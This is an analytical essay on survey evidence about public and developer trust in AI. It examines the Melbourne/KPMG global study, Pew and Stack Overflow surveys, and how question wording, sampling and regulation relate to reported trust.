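The label experiments involved at most a few hundred people and mostly used fictional products. Surveys collect thousands of people's views on the AI already around them, so they better show how many people trust it and whether that number is changing. The largest, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covers 48,340 adults in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, who answered online between November 2024 and January 2025. It comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that helped to fund it.

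Forty-six percent of respondents said they were at least somewhat willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Trust here included relying on a system's output and sharing information with it. A larger share (58%) judged AI systems trustworthy. Respondents had more faith in the systems' technical ability (65%) than in their safety and ethics (52%).

Gillespie and colleagues argue that the use of AI depends on trust, and that trust depends on adequate regulation. If both claims are right, a government that wants people to use AI should strengthen its rules. The evidence for the first claim is mixed, and the evidence for the second is weaker than it appears.

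### Do people use what they trust?

Among the respondents, 46% trusted AI and 66% used it at least every few months, so many people seem to use systems that they don't trust. Use exceeds trust only if occasional use is counted, since just 38% used AI every week.

People who trust AI more also tend to use it more. The correlation is 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Trust and use therefore share about 23% of their variation (the square of the correlation), so most of the differences in use are related to other factors. The pattern across countries is similar, with exceptions.

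| Country | Use AI at least every few months | Willing to trust AI | Consider rules and safeguards adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 92% | 79% | 70% |
| India | 92% | 76% | 73% |
| China | 89% | 68% | 69% |
| Latvia (EU) | 72% | 47% | 52% |
| Norway | 71% | 54% | 51% |
| Lithuania (EU) | 69% | 34% | 50% |
| Finland (EU) | 55% | 25% | 23% |
| United States | 53% | 41% | 29% |
| Germany (EU) | 51% | 32% | 33% |
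| Hungary (EU) | 50% | 54% | 45% |

Lithuanians use AI much more than Hungarians but trust it much less. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, trust also fell as use grew. The share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%.

American surveys show the same split. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. It found that 49% used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although the wording of the question had changed. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative one. Adults under 50 were twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Users who expect AI to harm society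 may still find a chatbot's answers reliable.

Surveys give conflicting evidence on whether distrust keeps people from using AI. Among employees in the Melbourne study who never used AI at work, 58% said it wasn't helpful, needed or used in their job, and only 12% said they didn't trust it. But in the full results of the Pew survey, *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 45% of people who didn't use chatbots called distrust of chatbots' accuracy a major reason. Lack of interest (60%) and worry about personal information (54%) were more common major reasons. Respondents in the Melbourne study picked reasons from a list, whereas Pew asked about each reason in turn, which tends to produce more agreement.

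### A profession that uses AI and checks it

Software developers are a useful test of trust in AI because they use it heavily and can often check its work by running the code. In annual surveys by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026)). But the share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 (The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*). The share who actively distrusted it rose from 31% to 46% (The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025)).

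A year later trust seemed to have soared. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses, announced that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But the 2026 question offered a new set of answers:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
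| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |

The 87% includes everyone who trusted AI under any of these conditions. A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could have chosen "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her mind. Because she checks the output, her answer would barely count as trust under Mayer and colleagues' definition. Trust may well have risen, since the tools improved and 62% of respondents now viewed AI favourably, but these two questions can't show by how much.

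The new question is still better because it is about what people trust AI to do. The answers also fit how developers use it. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those developing with AI used it to write code in areas they knew and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% let it deploy, run or repair live systems. Distrust seems to affect which tasks developers give to AI more than whether they use it.

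Developers who answer Stack Overflow's survey may not be typical, because the site recruits mainly through its own channels, which reach its most engaged users (Waters, 2026). In 2025 Stack Overflow also changed the survey's question about AI tools, from whether developers use them to how often (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026).

### Do stronger rules go with more trust?

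In the Melbourne study, people who considered the rules on AI adequate were much more likely to trust it (a correlation of 0.67). The correlation between country averages, calculated from the published scores for all 47 countries, is even higher, at about 0.91.

These figures measure people's opinions and are a poor guide to the rules themselves. Most respondents (83%) weren't aware of any AI law, regulation or policy in their country, so many of those who called the rules adequate can't have known of one. In the Czech Republic, where the EU's AI Act applies, only 5% knew of any.

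Trust in AI varied widely among EU members, even though they share the AI Act. The share of people willing to trust AI ranged from 25% in Finland to 54% in Hungary. Americans, whose AI standards are voluntary, were more trusting than Germans. In Germany, the share who considered AI rules adequate fell from 41% to 31% between 2022 and 2024, the period in which the EU adopted the Act. These comparisons are only a rough test of whether the law determines trust, because the Act's main duties had not begun and people could not yet have noticed any benefit from them.

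Part of the correlation comes from the wording of the questions. One of the four statements about rules was that there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with AI, and agreeing with it is close to saying that one trusts AI. Trust could also affect people's views of the rules, if those who like AI assume that somebody must be regulating it properly.

**Trust in institutions** is another possible explanation. Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to compare four influences on trust, and the "institutional" one was by far the strongest (0.62, against 0.23 for expected benefits). But this measure combined people's opinions of the law with their confidence in governments, companies, universities and hospitals to use AI in the public interest, so a high score could reflect general faith in institutions. In the United States, politics seems to matter too. Pew Research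 Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal since an earlier survey. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys.

In emerging economies, 82% of people had **experienced or observed benefits** from AI, compared with 65% in advanced economies. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may be more valuable where, for example, doctors are scarce.

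People in richer countries trust AI less, but people with high incomes are about twice as likely to trust it as people with low incomes. They are also more likely to think the rules are sufficient (69% against 28%). The income gap affects comparisons between countries because online panels in emerging economies attract unusually well-off, urban and educated people. In the Indian sample, 87% had a university degree. The differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, but this adjustment can't account for the views of people who never join online panels.

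Response style, such as a habit of agreeing with survey statements, may explain some of the pattern. In Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, majorities agreed that AI regulation was needed, that it was adequate and that there was too much of it. A habit of agreeing would produce this result, although one person could also hold all three views. But it can't be the whole explanation, because habitual agreement would also lead people in the most trusting countries to report more concern about AI's risks, and they did not.

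Changes over time are also evidence against a simple link between people's opinions of the rules and their trust in AI. Across the 17 countries, opinions of the rules stayed the same on average while trust fell. In South Korea, people came to think better of the rules without becoming more willing to rely on AI. In Japan, opinions of the rules improved slightly, yet the share willing to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21%. Good rules may still increase trust by making systems safer, but a survey taken at one moment can't detect that.

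### What people say would reassure them

The Melbourne team also asked whether particular measures would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Large majorities said yes to all of them:

- a right to keep one's data out of the system (86%)
- monitoring of its accuracy and reliability (84%)
- a way for humans to correct, override or challenge its output (84%)
- laws or policies on responsible use (84%)
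- compliance with international AI standards (83%)
- clear accountability when something goes wrong (82%)
- assurance by an independent third party (74%)

These answers are good evidence that people want safeguards, but they only weakly suggest that safeguards would change how much people trust AI. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing, because the question doesn't mention that an independent check might raise a product's price or delay it, and they don't have to choose one measure over another. The question also states that the safeguard is in place, whereas most people in real life would never hear of it. When researchers showed people actual seals, the seals generally had no effect on trust unless people already trusted the issuer.

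People may also ask for safeguards because they are worried. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people who said safeguards would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72% to 80%, while trust fell. To find out whether a right to human review increases trust, the health authority would have to offer it to some randomly chosen patients before others and compare the two groups.

### How the question changes the answer

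Americans' trust in AI can look moderate or almost non-existent, depending on whom or what pollsters ask them to trust and which answers count as trust.

| What Americans were asked about | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to trust AI systems (Gillespie and colleagues) | November 2024 to January 2025 | 41% at least somewhat willing |
| Trust in AI (YouGov (2026)) | February 2026 | 35% trust it a fair amount or more |
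| Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew) | February 2026 | 33% have at least some, 8% at least quite a bit |
| Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | February 2026 | 25% have at least some, 5% at least quite a bit |

The same survey answers can be reported as showing either that a third of Americans have confidence in AI companies or that fewer than one in ten have much. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government rose from 62% to 67%, while the share with little or no confidence in AI companies stayed at 59%.

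Trust also depends on what a system is for. The Melbourne team randomly assigned people to answer about AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, generative AI or AI in general. Of those asked about healthcare, 52% were willing to trust it, compared with 42% of those asked about hiring and promotion. Because the assignment was random, this is one of the few differences in the survey with a clear cause. Questions about named products are rarer. Pew asked who uses ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots, but use is a poor measure of trust, as the example of the developers shows.

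Experts' answers also depend on the question. Pew Research Center's *How the US public and AI experts view artificial intelligence* compared 5,410 US adults, surveyed in August 2024, with a separate group of AI experts. A news summary, *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), reports that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Yet the experts had hardly more confidence in AI companies. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite figures showing that 55% of the experts had little or none, compared with 59% of the public.

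### Whether falling trust is a bad sign

In *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2026), Faverio and Kikuchi report that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, up from 37% in 2021. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people who use AI more have learned its limits and now rely on it more carefully. If so, their trust is better calibrated than before, and governments would be wrong to try to restore it to its earlier level.

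But the survey can't confirm this explanation, because it didn't measure how well the systems worked. AI models improved greatly between 2022 and 2024, so people may have trusted them too much at first or too little later. Despite lower trust, two-thirds of employees who used AI admitted that they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes.

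A survey can test calibration if its questions have right answers. The health authority could ask nurses how many heart attacks in a hundred they think the triage tool misses in women and in men, and compare their estimates with the measured rates. If it asked again after an update, it would learn whether the nurses had noticed the change. It could also ask patients to estimate how often the app gives the wrong advice about chest pain.

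Residents who have never heard of the ranked list are harder to survey. In the Melbourne study, 47% of respondents didn't know that social media uses AI, although 90% used social media. If the authority asked residents whether they trust "AI in healthcare", they would probably think of a doctor reading a scan, and their approval wouldn't show whether they trust the ranking.
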